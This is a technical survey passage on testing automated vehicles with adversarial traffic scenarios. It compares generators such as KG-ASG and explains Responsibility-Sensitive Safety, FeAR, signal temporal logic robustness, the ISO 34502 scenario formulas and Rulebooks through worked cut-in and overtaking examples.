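
The placement largely determines whether the adversary stays on the road, while the model of the approach determines how natural its acceleration is. Adv-BMT has the best velocity divergence, but its adversary drives off the road in 62.3% of scenarios, so ranking the methods by velocity divergence alone would put the least plausible one first.

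COSTER's figures are good but incomplete. Kim and Choi do not give their formula for the divergence, so 0.0983 can be compared only with other values in their table. Their trajectories have a point every half second, which is too coarse to show a brief jolt. The collision rate is 100% because every scenario is built starting from a crash, and they do not check whether the tested vehicle could have avoided it. Even if the approach and the position at impact are both typical, the tested vehicle may have had no time to react.

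*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator in which a language model chooses one car to cause the collision and up to two others to restrict the tested vehicle's room for escape. The program then selects their paths from 32 candidates per car and applies filters for traffic rules and physical limits. The tested vehicle replayed its path without reacting in these tests.

| Filters | Collision achieved | Acceleration violations | Sideways acceleration violations |
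|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.2% | 58.8% | 25.4% |
| traffic rules | 92.6% | 89.8% | 20.0% |
| physical limits | 84.4% | 13.0% | 19.4% |
| both | 92.4% | 13.0% | 19.4% |

Acceleration violations were more frequent with the traffic rules alone than with no filter. The physical filter reduced them greatly, but Wang, Xiong and colleagues describe it as a hard gate that rejects every trajectory beyond the limits, so it should have left none. They may have measured violations against stricter limits than the filter uses. They state neither the limits nor whether the percentages refer to time steps or whole scenarios, so 13.0% is hard to compare with Xiao and colleagues' figures for other generators.

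KG-ASG's distribution of speeds was much closer to recorded driving than those of the seven other methods in its main comparison, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.886 compared with at least 6.2 for the others. Its distribution of accelerations was further from recorded driving than those of all but one of the other methods. Most of the values for the other methods come from earlier papers, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as a strict ranking.

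None of these figures measures cooperation between the cars. Each car's driving may be unremarkable on its own, even when together the cars box in the tested vehicle. If three drivers each do something that one driver in a hundred would do at that moment, and they act independently, the probability of the combination is one in a million. Measures that pool the cars' speeds and accelerations do not reflect this joint probability.

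### How strict the prior should be

Anyone generating adversarial manoeuvres has to choose how strongly to favour plausible ones, which the weight λ sets in STRIVE's objective. With a large λ, the adversary behaves like the drivers in the recordings, who almost never crash. Suppose a mistake occurs once in a million kilometres. A training set of 10,000 km has a 99% chance of containing no example of it, and the model then has no basis for distinguishing the mistake from something that never happens. A fleet that drives 100 million kilometres would encounter it about a hundred times. Koren and Kochenderfer argue along these lines that even unlikely collisions matter for a large fleet, and that a tester cannot assume other road users will behave sensibly. Tiredness, drink and panic cause many of the manoeuvres that a large λ excludes.

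A weak prior has the opposite defect, because it permits movements that no real car could make. A search for collisions will exploit these movements, since they may be the easiest way to hit a competent driver. Without its filters, KG-ASG had an acceleration violation rate of 58.8%. Retraining the vehicle on such collisions teaches it to avoid events that cannot happen, and may make it brake needlessly in ordinary traffic. Wang, Huang and colleagues describe both failures in earlier work, where models that follow the data tend to reproduce frequent patterns and random disturbances added for variety often produce physically unrealistic movement.

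The engineer can resolve part of the conflict by treating feasibility and likelihood separately. This means excluding impossible motions, however dangerous, because they will never occur on the road, and keeping improbable motions but giving them a low weight. *SaFeR* confines its adversary to actions that are likely under its traffic model, which keeps the motion smooth but also removes rare mistakes. A method that reported those mistakes with their estimated frequency would let the developer decide which to prepare for.

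This separation has limits. In KG-ASG, a physical filter reduced the collision rate by 0.2 percentage points when the traffic rules were already in force but by 11.8 points without them, so it is unclear how much such a filter lowers the rate in general. Real crashes also include skids and panic braking close to the physical limits, and a slightly too strict filter would remove them. The estimated frequency is least reliable for the rarest manoeuvres, because the model has seen no examples of them. Crash records could supply some of what ordinary recordings lack, but until they do, a traffic model's likelihood for such a manoeuvre is at best a rough order of magnitude.

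### A plausible manoeuvre that nobody could survive by skill

Two cars approach each other at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a road with lanes 3 m wide. Both are 1.8 m wide and keep to the middle of their lanes, so they would pass 1.2 m apart. When they are 40 m apart, the oncoming driver falls asleep or tries to avoid an animal, and the car veers across the centre line with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s².

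The cars are 40 m apart and closing at 50 m/s, so they meet after 40/50 = 0.8 s. In that time the oncoming car, accelerating sideways at 4 m/s², moves ½ × 4 × 0.8² = 1.28 m, which is enough for a collision. Its sideways acceleration is below 6.0 m/s² and its rate of turn is only 0.16 rad/s, so it passes all the limits in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation*, and drivers do move into the path of oncoming cars by mistake. If the tested vehicle needs 0.75 s to react, it has 0.05 s left. Braking at 7.6 m/s² for that long would reduce its speed by 0.4 m/s, and swerving at 6 m/s² would move it less than 1 cm.

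Conversely, a car that moved into the tested vehicle's lane within one second, 100 m ahead and at 20 m/s, would be making an impossible manoeuvre. A tested vehicle travelling at 30 m/s could avoid it by braking at only 0.5 m/s², or about 0.54 m/s² after the same delay. If the tested vehicle crashed, the crash would reveal a real fault in its software, but a plausibility filter would have discarded the scenario.

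## Safe distance, proper response and blame: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Most people would blame the driver who fell asleep and crossed the centre line, but none of the measures described so far can express that judgement, which depends on what each road user owed the others. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turned such duties into formulas. The paper came from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines what distance is safe, how road users must respond once they have lost it, and who is to blame for a collision.

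No vehicle can be sure of avoiding every collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars beside it from steering into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore ask only that an autonomous vehicle never cause a collision and that it make up for reasonable mistakes by others. They sum up tort law's duty of care in five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a collision if you can do so without causing another.

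### The safe distance, term by term

The gap between two cars is safe if they would not touch even in the worst case. In that case, the leading car suddenly brakes at the maximum rate assumed in the model, and the car behind accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes at a moderate rate until it stops.

Let v₁ be the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the leader. During the response time ρ, the car behind accelerates at no more than a. It then brakes at b₁ or harder, while the leader brakes at no more than b₂. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators. The table uses ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b₁ = 4 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s².

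| Term | Meaning | In the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ρ + ½aρ² | distance the tested vehicle covers before braking | 31 m |
| + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) | its braking distance, from 32 m/s | 128 m |
| − v₂² / (2b₂) | the leader's stopping distance | −25 m |
| total | safe distance | 134 m |

If the total is negative, the safe distance is zero. The adversary leaves 20 m in case A and 8 m in case B, so both gaps are far too short. For two cars driving towards each other, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, and the car in its proper lane may brake more gently than the other.

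### Dangerous situations and the response owed

Cars in neighbouring lanes often drive side by side, which is safe as long as both stay in lane, so RSS also defines a safe lateral distance. The distance is safe if both cars could drift towards each other with a limited sideways acceleration during the response time, then brake sideways until the drift stops, and still have a small margin between them for normal wobble.

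For example, an adversary moves sideways towards the tested vehicle at 1 m/s. With a response time of 1 s, sideways acceleration of up to 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of at least 0.8 m/s², it covers 1.1 m before it starts to brake and 0.9 m while braking. The tested vehicle could drift about 0.1 m in the same time. With a margin of 0.1 m, the safe lateral distance is 2.2 m.

A situation is dangerous when the longitudinal and the lateral distance are both unsafe. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, a 2024 paper that builds on RSS, adds that this state must last for a chosen minimum time. The proper response depends on which of the two distances the cars lost last:

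- If they lost the longitudinal distance last, one car has come too close to another in its path. The car behind may accelerate at up to a during the response time and must then brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe. The leader must not brake harder than b₂.
- If they lost the lateral distance last, one car has moved across towards another. After the response time, both must brake sideways until they no longer approach each other. Neither has to slow down.

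A road user is responsible for a collision if it did not respond properly. Being in a dangerous situation is not itself a breach. In the head-on example, the cars were already too close lengthwise when the sleeping driver drifted across, so the sleeping driver had to stop the drift and is responsible because they did not. The other driver only had to stay in lane.

### Why nobody collides if everybody complies

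The proof that RSS prevents collisions covers two cars at a time, starting from a situation that is not dangerous. Before the cars can collide, both the longitudinal and lateral distances must become unsafe. The danger begins when the second of these becomes unsafe, and until then that distance was still safe. A safe distance is defined so that the proper response prevents contact in that direction. The response ends with the cars either at a safe distance again or no longer approaching each other. The same argument then applies to each later dangerous moment.

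Considering cars in pairs is enough because the duties never conflict. Each duty limits how a car may accelerate or move sideways, and a car with several neighbours obeys the strictest limit. If a car also had to speed up when another approached from behind, its duties could conflict, since the car in front might be braking at the same time.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives a cleaner proof for one car following another, showing that the gap is smallest either at the start or when the car behind has stopped, so only these two moments need checking. This is true only if the leader's assumed braking is harder than the follower's. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, the follower holds its speed for 1 s and then brakes at 8 m/s², and the leader brakes at 4 m/s². The safe-distance formula gives zero, but the follower needs 4 m. A developer who assumes an autonomous vehicle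 has very good brakes could make this error.

The full result rests on these assumptions:

- All road users comply at all times.
- Nobody brakes harder than b₂, and everyone can respond within ρ and brake at b₁ on the road as it is.
- The braking expected of a follower is weaker than the hardest braking expected of a leader.
- Every pair of cars starts outside danger.
- Road users know each other's positions and speeds. Hasuo lists errors of perception among the problems that still need work.
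- The lanes run alongside one another. Junctions need further definitions of priority, for which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that the same argument works.

A following car is guaranteed not to hit the car ahead as long as that car brakes within the limit and does not reverse. In a cut-in, however, the guarantee depends on the adversary, which has already broken the rules. The theorem therefore cannot predict whether the tested vehicle will crash in cases A and B. It implies only that if the cars collide, at least one of them responded improperly.

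### Who is to blame in case A

The cars in the cut-in are well within 134 m of each other before the adversary changes lane, so the safe lateral distance is the last to be lost. The adversary then has to stop moving sideways, and the tested vehicle only has to stay in its lane. Because the adversary keeps moving sideways, it is responsible for any collision that follows.

Suppose the tested vehicle nevertheless follows the braking rule for a car behind. It holds its speed for 1 s after the adversary enters, then brakes at 4 m/s². When it starts braking, the gap is 10 m, but it needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m to avoid a collision. It hits the adversary at a closing speed of √(10² − 2 × 4 × 10) = 4.5 m/s, although it has done more than the basic rules require.

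The fifth rule changes this verdict because it requires the tested vehicle to carry out a legal evasive manoeuvre, if it has one, when another road user has not responded properly. The tested vehicle plans the manoeuvre on the assumption that the other road user keeps its present acceleration. The manoeuvre must avoid the collision, end out of danger and obey the basic rules towards everyone else. It may include braking of up to b₂, here 8 m/s². With 10 m left, braking slightly harder than 5 m/s² avoids contact. At 8 m/s², the tested vehicle is also out of danger 2.4 s later, when it has slowed to about 11 m/s and is 9 m behind the adversary. A legal manoeuvre existed, so the tested vehicle shares responsibility for the crash.

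*Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a Mobileye white paper that applies RSS to 37 common types of crash, describes a milder version of this duty. A car behind an unsafe cut-in has to make a "minimal evasive effort" with "moderate braking force", and braking at 4 m/s² might satisfy that. The 2017 definition also gives no response time for the evasive duty. This matters in case B, where the cars collide after 0.8 s but braking at 6.25 m/s² from the moment of entry would have prevented the collision.

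| Duty of the tested vehicle | Case A, braking at 4 m/s² after 1 s | Case B, no braking before impact |
|---|---|---|
| basic rules only | not responsible | not responsible |
| moderate braking after 1 s | not responsible, if 4 m/s² is moderate | not responsible |
| braking up to 8 m/s² after 1 s | responsible | not responsible |
| braking up to 8 m/s² at once | responsible | responsible |

When the response time starts also matters. If the adversary moves sideways at 1 m/s, it breaks its duty when it is 1.2 m from the tested vehicle's side. In a lane 3.5 m wide with cars 1.8 m wide, this happens about 0.4 s before it crosses the line. If the tested vehicle starts its 1 s response then, it begins braking in case A with 13.75 m left and needs only 3.6 m/s², so braking at 4 m/s² prevents the crash. In case B, it would begin braking with 1.75 m left and would need 29 m/s².

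RSS is therefore clear about the adversary but not about the tested vehicle. A tester who uses it to judge cut-ins has to specify how soon and how hard the vehicle must brake to make up for the adversary's mistake.

### How the safe distance relates to simpler measures

A simple threshold can replace RSS only if every gap that passes the threshold is also safe under RSS. The table compares some common thresholds at the speeds of the cut-in.

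| Condition | Smallest gap that passes |
|---|---|
| required deceleration of at most 4 m/s², after 1 s | 22.5 m |
| time to collision of at least 3 s | 30 m |
| time headway of at least 2 s | 60 m |
| PICUD of at least zero, with a 1 s delay and both cars braking at 6 m/s² | 72 m |
| RSS safe distance | 134 m |

No threshold on TTC or required deceleration guarantees the RSS safe distance at all speeds. Two cars 5 m apart, both travelling at 30 m/s, pass any such threshold, while RSS requires 103 m. A long enough headway does guarantee the safe distance. At 30 m/s, 5.3 s is enough even if the leader is stationary. PICUD also compares stopping distances, and it matches RSS if the braking rates are the same and the follower is assumed to accelerate during the delay. Westhofen and colleagues describe a similar measure from accident research, the Stopping Distance Index, which is partly based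 on PICUD.

The implication does hold in the other direction for required deceleration. A safe gap guarantees that braking at b₁ after the response time will be enough, because RSS allows for a leader that holds its speed.

Hasuo describes a graded RSS score, calculated as the actual gap minus the safe distance. This gives −114 m in case A and −126 m in case B. The scores are close, although A requires moderate braking and B an emergency stop. The two cars 5 m apart score −98 m. The score measures how far the gap falls short of the worst-case safe distance, which is a poor guide to how hard the tested vehicle has to brake now.

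Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, find the RSS distances too cautious for generating tests, because they would exclude near-crashes that a vehicle could still avoid. They remove the response time and let both cars brake at their physical limits, which gives

d_limit = max( v₁²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂), (v₁ − v₂)²/(2(b₁ − b₂)) ).

The second term is meant for a case the RSS formula does not cover, in which the follower brakes harder than its leader. If the leader does not brake at all, the term becomes (v₁ − v₂)²/(2b₁), the gap at which the required deceleration equals b₁. But the term is too large when the two braking rates are similar. In the cut-in with b₁ = 8 and b₂ = 7 m/s², the leader stops long before the speeds could match, so 28 m is enough, but the term gives 50 m.

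### Searching for collisions with an RSS reward

A search for collisions can also take fault into account. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, added RSS to adaptive stress testing because the original method kept finding unavoidable failures, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. In their simulation, a simple program drives a car towards a crossing, keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. The search program controls one pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed.

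With the new reward, a collision counts as a failure only if the car responded improperly in more than a chosen share of the time steps. For a run without such a failure, the penalty depends on the actual share of time steps with an improper response, instead of the distance to the pedestrian. Corso and colleagues intended this change to guide the search towards faulty driving, but the printed formula makes the penalty grow with the share. That would guide the search away from faulty driving, and is probably a sign error.

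They trained a search program with each reward, drew 1,000 sequences of actions from it and kept those that ended in a collision. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. In one, the pedestrian walks into the side of the car as it slows down. With the RSS reward, every collision included improper responses, and in most of them the car responded improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, measurement errors keep the car from stopping at all when the pedestrian steps out in front of it.

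The experiment shows that a search can be steered towards a chosen definition of fault. It is weaker evidence that the definition is right, because Corso and colleagues used the same RSS rules to reward the search and to judge who was at fault. They used only the basic rules, without the evasive duty, so a car that keeps going and hits a pedestrian who stepped out within the safe distance counts as driving properly, even if it could have braked in time. Some of the collisions for which the car was "not at fault" may therefore have been avoidable, as in case A. They also set the response time to zero, which suits a simulated car with no delay but would be too strict for a real one.

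Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, used a simpler reward. At each step within the car's detection range, their simulated pedestrian earns 2 points if its distance from the car is below the RSS distance and loses 2 points otherwise. They call every step below the RSS distance an improper response by the car. This confuses danger with fault, since a car already braking as hard as it can would count as responding improperly until the distance is safe again. A collision earns nothing, so the reward favours a long period at close range over a crash.

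### The choice of parameters

Every RSS verdict depends on parameter values that the model does not supply. Hasuo quotes one set from a study of recorded driving, with a response time of 0.3 s. The table shows how the safe distance changes with the parameter values, with acceleration during the response time fixed at 2 m/s².

| Response time | Follower's braking | Leader's braking | Safe distance in the cut-in | Both cars at 30 m/s |
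|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 134 m | 103 m |
| 0.3 s (quoted by Hasuo) | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 101 m | 70 m |
| 0.3 s | 7 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 51 m | 20 m |
| 1 s, slippery road | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 237 m | 175 m |

*VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews studies that fitted the parameters to recorded driving and reports that values matching average behaviour may be too lax in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. Values fixed at the design stage have the same problem because grip and braking ability vary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that choosing the parameters involves a trade-off between safety and usefulness. If a follower had to expect unlimited braking from the leader, it would need to treat every moving car as stationary, and traffic could not flow. They want regulators to choose the values and allow different ones for wet or icy roads.

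This reply works for the adversary in case A. Even if the tested vehicle could respond instantly and brake as hard as the leader, a gap of 20 m would be safe only if both could brake at 12.5 m/s² or more, which ordinary cars cannot do, so no reasonable choice of values would excuse the cut-in. The verdict on the tested vehicle, however, changes if the limit for evasive braking falls from 8 to 4 m/s².

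### Road users out of sight

RSS requires a vehicle to assume that any place it cannot see may contain a road user moving at any speed, unless that assumption would be unreasonable. It is unreasonable to assume a speed above a limit set for that place, or a situation that could arise only after somebody had broken the rules. Without these exceptions, a car could never pull out past a building, because another car might always be approaching fast enough to hit it.

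The exceptions can leave a crash with no one clearly to blame. Suppose the tested vehicle follows another car at the safe distance of 103 m, both at 30 m/s. The car ahead swerves round a stationary car at the last moment, and the tested vehicle hits the stationary car. The tested vehicle was entitled to assume that the car ahead would brake for any obstacle. The car that swerved breached its duty but was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that there may be no clear responsibility. They reply that the crash could not happen if everyone complied. That defends the theorem, but many road users in an adversarial test do not comply.

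The evasive duty closes part of the gap. If the car ahead is 4.5 m long and swerves when it is 10 m from the stationary car, the tested vehicle first sees the stationary car from about 117 m away. After a response time of 1 s, it can stop in time by braking at 5.2 m/s². If it brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the stationary car and is responsible after all.

### Ordinary gaps that RSS calls unsafe

Many drivers learn to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 60 m at 30 m/s. With the first set of values in the table, RSS requires 103 m, or 3.4 s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that drivers on motorways commonly keep less than 45 m, the distance needed to stop from 30 m/s at 10 m/s². If every car kept 103 m, a lane could carry about 1,000 cars an hour at 30 m/s, compared with about 1,700 at 60 m. Other drivers would also repeatedly move into the long gaps.

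Two replies weaken this objection. First, an unsafe distance is not a breach as long as the vehicle responds to it, so a test that counts moments below the safe distance as faults misuses the model. Second, a faster response and harder braking shorten the safe distance, to 20 m in the third row of the table. But that requires braking at 7 m/s², which is unpleasant for passengers and risky if the car behind is close. Hasuo also points to an extension that lets the vehicle swerve as well as brake, so that shorter gaps can count as safe.

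### Causes, and departures from the rules that help others

RSS assigns responsibility to whoever broke a rule. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, object that it does not explicitly consider causation, which is an important condition for responsibility, especially in law. They measure instead how far one road user's action reduces the options of another:

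FeAR = (V_expected − V_actual) / V_expected.

V is the size of the set of accelerations that the affected road user could choose without colliding. V_actual is its size given what the other road user did, and V_expected is its size if the other road user had made the move expected under social or legal norms. George and colleagues limit the result to between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means the action left no way to avoid a collision, and 0 means it left as many options as the expected move.

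In a simplified version of the cut-in, the tested vehicle can only choose a constant acceleration between −8 and 2 m/s², a range of 10 m/s². If the adversary stays in its own lane, as expected, no acceleration in this range leads to a collision. In case A, the cut-in forces the tested vehicle to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, which leaves a range of 5.5 m/s² and gives a FeAR of 0.45. In case B, the remaining range is 1.75 m/s² and the FeAR is 0.83. Both adversaries broke the same RSS rule, but the one in case B removed far more of the tested vehicle's collision-free accelerations.

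A negative value means that the action left the other road user more options than the expected move would have, and George and colleagues call such an action courteous. Suppose a car should brake behind a slower one but instead moves into an empty lane without slowing down. It has not made the proper response, but the driver in front can now brake hard without being hit from behind. RSS classifies this the same way as driving straight on, but the sign of the FeAR distinguishes them. RSS allows some departures from traffic law. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Mobileye's summary of the model, a vehicle may have to cross a lane line to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. However, the 2017 definition requires every evasive manoeuvre to obey the basic rules of RSS.

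FeAR still needs a rule for how a vehicle is expected to move. The simplest one that George and colleagues consider is that it continues at the same speed in the same direction. Under that rule, an adversary already drifting sideways at a steady 1 m/s would be doing what is expected, so its FeAR for the cut-in would be zero. They suggest that a model such as RSS could supply the expected move instead. RSS would then define how a vehicle should move, and FeAR would measure how much a departure from that restricted or helped others.

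## Traffic rules as logical formulas, and degrees of violation

RSS covers only a few of the duties that traffic law imposes on drivers. A vehicle can breach some of the others without coming near anyone, for instance by driving past a stopped school bus. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing such rules so that a program can check a trajectory against them. It also measures by how much the trajectory satisfies or violates each rule.

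### One rule and its robustness

Take the rule that the gap to the car ahead is always at least 2 m. In STL it reads

G (d(t) − 2 ≥ 0),

where d(t) is the gap at time t and G, for "globally", means at every moment of the run. The robustness value of the rule is the smallest margin by which it holds:

ρ = the minimum over t of (d(t) − 2).

A positive value means the trajectory follows the rule throughout, and a negative value means it breaks the rule at some point. In case A, suppose the tested vehicle starts braking after 0.75 s, when 12.5 m of the gap remain, and holds its speed once it has slowed to 20 m/s.

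| Braking | Smallest gap | Robustness | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 4.2 m | +2.2 | kept |
| 5 m/s² | 2.5 m | +0.5 | kept |
| 4.5 m/s² | 1.4 m | −0.6 | broken |
| 4 m/s² | 0 m | −2 | broken |

The sign of the robustness value shows whether the trajectory kept the rule, and its size shows how close the trajectory came to the opposite verdict. Robustness can therefore serve as a severity measure, and a search program can try to lower its value. Suppose the tested vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and the program varies the adversary's speed. At 20 m/s the robustness is +2.2, at 19.5 m/s it is +0.9, and at 19 m/s it is −0.3. A yes-or-no check would return "kept" for the first two runs and would not show that the second came closer to a violation.

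Larger formulas combine smaller ones, and their robustness is calculated from that of the smaller formulas. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores driving software against 19 rules, gives the standard definitions.

| Formula | Meaning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| not φ | φ is false | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | both are true | the lower of the two values |
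| G φ | φ is true at every moment | the lowest value over time |
| F φ | φ is true at some moment | the highest value over time |

### Units, duration and rules that never apply

Suppose the rule also requires the tested vehicle to stay below 31 m/s. In the run with braking at 5 m/s², the margins are 0.5 m for the gap and 1 m/s for the speed, so the gap determines the robustness, which is 0.5. If the gap is measured in centimetres, the margins become 50 and 1, and the speed determines the robustness instead. It also does so if each margin is divided by its own limit, which gives 0.25 for the gap and 0.03 for the speed. The rule is kept in all three cases, but a search would try to shrink the gap in the first and to make the tested vehicle speed up in the other two. Engineers have to decide how many metres count as much as one metre per second, because STL doesn't specify this.

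The minimum also doesn't reflect how long a breach lasts. If the tested vehicle brakes at 4.5 m/s² and keeps braking after the speeds match, the gap is below 2 m for about a second. If it stops braking when the speeds match, it follows the adversary at 1.4 m for as long as both hold their speed. The robustness is −0.6 in both cases. Adding up the shortfall over time, as time-integrated TTC does, gives about 0.4 m·s in the first case and 6.3 m·s in the second after ten seconds of following. But with a sum, a long, slight breach can score as worse than a brief near-collision. Chang and colleagues use the worst moment as their default score for clearance and offer the sum as an alternative.

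A vehicle can score well on a conditional rule because the condition never arises. One such rule is "whenever the gap is below 5 m, the tested vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² or harder". Its robustness at each moment is the higher of two margins, the gap minus 5 and the braking minus 4. A vehicle that correctly brakes at 5 m/s² with a car 3 m ahead scores +1, while a vehicle with failed brakes scores +195 if the next car is 200 m away. A test report should therefore state how often the condition was true, as well as the score.

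Finally, some margins stop changing even as the violation gets worse. The gap cannot fall below zero, so this rule scores −2 for both a gentle touch and a crash at 10 m/s. Chang and colleagues found the same defect in a rule against leaving the road. Once the whole car is off the road, the area of the car outside it stays constant however far the car travels, so they added the square of the car's distance from the road. They score collisions by kinetic energy instead of distance, so that score roughly measures harm.

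### The critical scenarios of ISO 34502

STL can also describe what the adversary does. ISO 34502, a standard for testing automated driving by scenarios, lists 24 ways in which other traffic can endanger a vehicle on a motorway. They combine three kinds of road (main road, merge and exit), two behaviours of the tested vehicle (keeping or changing lane) and four of the adversary (cutting in, cutting out, approaching fast from behind, and driving slowly in front). *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* writes all 24 with one template:

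scenario = safe at first, and road type, and starting positions, and tested vehicle's behaviour, and adversary's behaviour.

In a cut-in, the tested vehicle keeps its lane until danger arises. The adversary starts outside that lane and is in it, ahead of the tested vehicle, either when the danger arises or within a set time afterwards. All 24 formulas use the RSS definition of danger, with both the longitudinal and lateral distances unsafe for a minimum time, but they leave out the RSS rules on how vehicles must respond and who is to blame.

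Its parameters include a response time of 0.6 s and braking of 6 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. With these values, the safe distance is 53 m when both cars drive at 30 m/s, close to the German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h. In the cut-in, the safe distance is 85 m, so cases A and B both count as dangerous, whatever the tested vehicle does next.

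The "safe at first" part prevents another vacuous result. In STL, "φ until ψ" is true if ψ is true at the start, even if φ is never true. Early versions of the formulas lacked this part, so most were trivially true of recordings that began with the cars already too close.

The researchers tested seven of the formulas on cars in highD, the German motorway recordings. The data contain no merges or exits, which rules out 16 scenarios, and the program could not handle the one that involves three vehicles. Of 99,656 pairs of cars that were too close at some point, 32,398 had first been safe for 0.6 s. The table shows the share of these that matched at least one formula, with and without the requirement that the danger last 0.6 s.

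| Reading of the standard | Danger of any duration | Danger lasting at least 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| literal | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| also counts a car that is itself speeding up or braking | 93.5% | 94.1% |
| also counts cars alongside, and cut-ins from behind | 96.1% | 96.8% |

The literal reading of the standard misses a quarter of the cases, mainly because it defines "acceleration" and "deceleration" by which car is faster. A car that brakes sharply but is still faster than the one behind it fits neither definition. Changing how long the danger must last hardly affects this finding.

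The figures do not show that the formulas detect real danger. The paper reports 100% precision, meaning no false alarms, but false alarms were impossible because every formula contains the definition of danger that the researchers used to select the cases. No one had labelled the recordings independently. Finding 32,398 episodes of "danger" in collision-free traffic also suggests that the definition is broad. Some of these are probably the same encounter counted twice, once from each car, since the literal formulas for a fast car behind and a slow car in front each matched exactly 21,941 times.

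The number of dangerous cut-ins depends heavily on the definition. In an earlier analysis of highD, which the paper uses for comparison, Schneider and colleagues found 144 when danger meant a TTC below 4 s and 7,219 when it meant a headway below 2 s. The broadest version of the ISO formulas gives 9,364. The paper describes this as similar to 7,219 and therefore natural, but the broadest version also counts cars that enter the lane behind the tested vehicle. The literal version counts only cars entering in front, as Schneider and colleagues did, and gives 4,091.

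The danger formula also fails as a graded measure, according to an appendix to the paper. Its lengthwise part requires the other car to be ahead and the distance x between the two front bumpers to be at most D, the safe distance plus the length of a car. Because "and" takes the lower value, the robustness is the lower of x and D − x. With a car 4.5 m long, D is 89 m. The distance x is 24.5 m in case A and 12.5 m in case B, and these are also the robustness values of "danger", so the closer cut-in ranks as less dangerous. The paper's remedy is to compare 1/x with 1/D. The new formula is true of exactly the same trajectories, but its robustness is 0.03 for A and 0.07 for B, so two equivalent formulas can rank the same trajectories in opposite orders.

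### Breaking a lesser rule to keep a greater one

A vehicle cannot always obey every rule. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The lane is 3.5 m wide, the cyclist takes up the metre nearest the kerb, and the car is 1.8 m wide. The car should leave 1.5 m of clearance, but passing within the lane would leave only 0.7 m. The cyclist rides at 4 m/s for the next 400 m, and the car would otherwise drive at 10 m/s.

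| Choice | Clearance too small by | Over the line by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay behind | 0 | 0 | 60 s |
| squeeze past within the lane | 0.8 m | 0 | 0 |
| cross the line to pass | 0 | 0.8 m | 0 |

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to choose between trajectories. In a Rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every trajectory a degree of violation, with zero for full compliance, and the rules are ranked by priority. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for each rule it breaks more severely, there is a higher-ranking rule it breaks less severely. When every rule has its own rank, this means comparing the trajectories on the top rule first and moving to the next rule only if they tie. The degrees never have to be added, so violations measured in metres and violations measured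 in seconds don't need a common scale.

None of the three choices causes a collision, so the order of the other rules decides:

- With clearance first, then the line, then progress, the car stays behind the cyclist.
- With clearance first, then progress, then the line, it crosses.
- With the line first, then progress, then clearance, it squeezes past.

If the Rulebook ranks clearance first and leaves the line and progress unranked against each other, squeezing past is the worst choice and the other two are not comparable with each other. Censi and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage for developers. Under this ranking, a tester could fail a vehicle only for squeezing past.

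Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2021), in *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks*, consider a similar case, with a parked car in a narrow lane. They use the first of these orders, so the best trajectory is to stop behind the parked car indefinitely. If developers do not want that, Collin and colleagues suggest changing the order or the measures, for example by requiring less clearance at low speed so that the autonomous vehicle can creep past.

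Changing the order also creates a problem, because the priorities are absolute. If progress ranked above the rule against crossing the line, saving one second would justify crossing it, even behind a cyclist riding at 9 m/s. A weighted sum could allow crossing only to avoid a longer delay, but a long enough delay would then also justify passing too close to the cyclist. Chang and colleagues prefer explicit priorities to weights because a weighted score does not guarantee that safety outranks convenience.

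The law instead handles the cyclist with an exception. *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, a chapter of Britain's Highway Code, allows drivers to cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph (4.5 m/s) or less, if this is necessary and the road is clear. Logic can express this too. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that adds layers of exceptions to a base rule, so crossing the line is not a breach when the exception applies. With the exception included, the first order matches the Code, and the car crosses the line to pass a cyclist at 4 m/s but stays behind one at 9 m/s.

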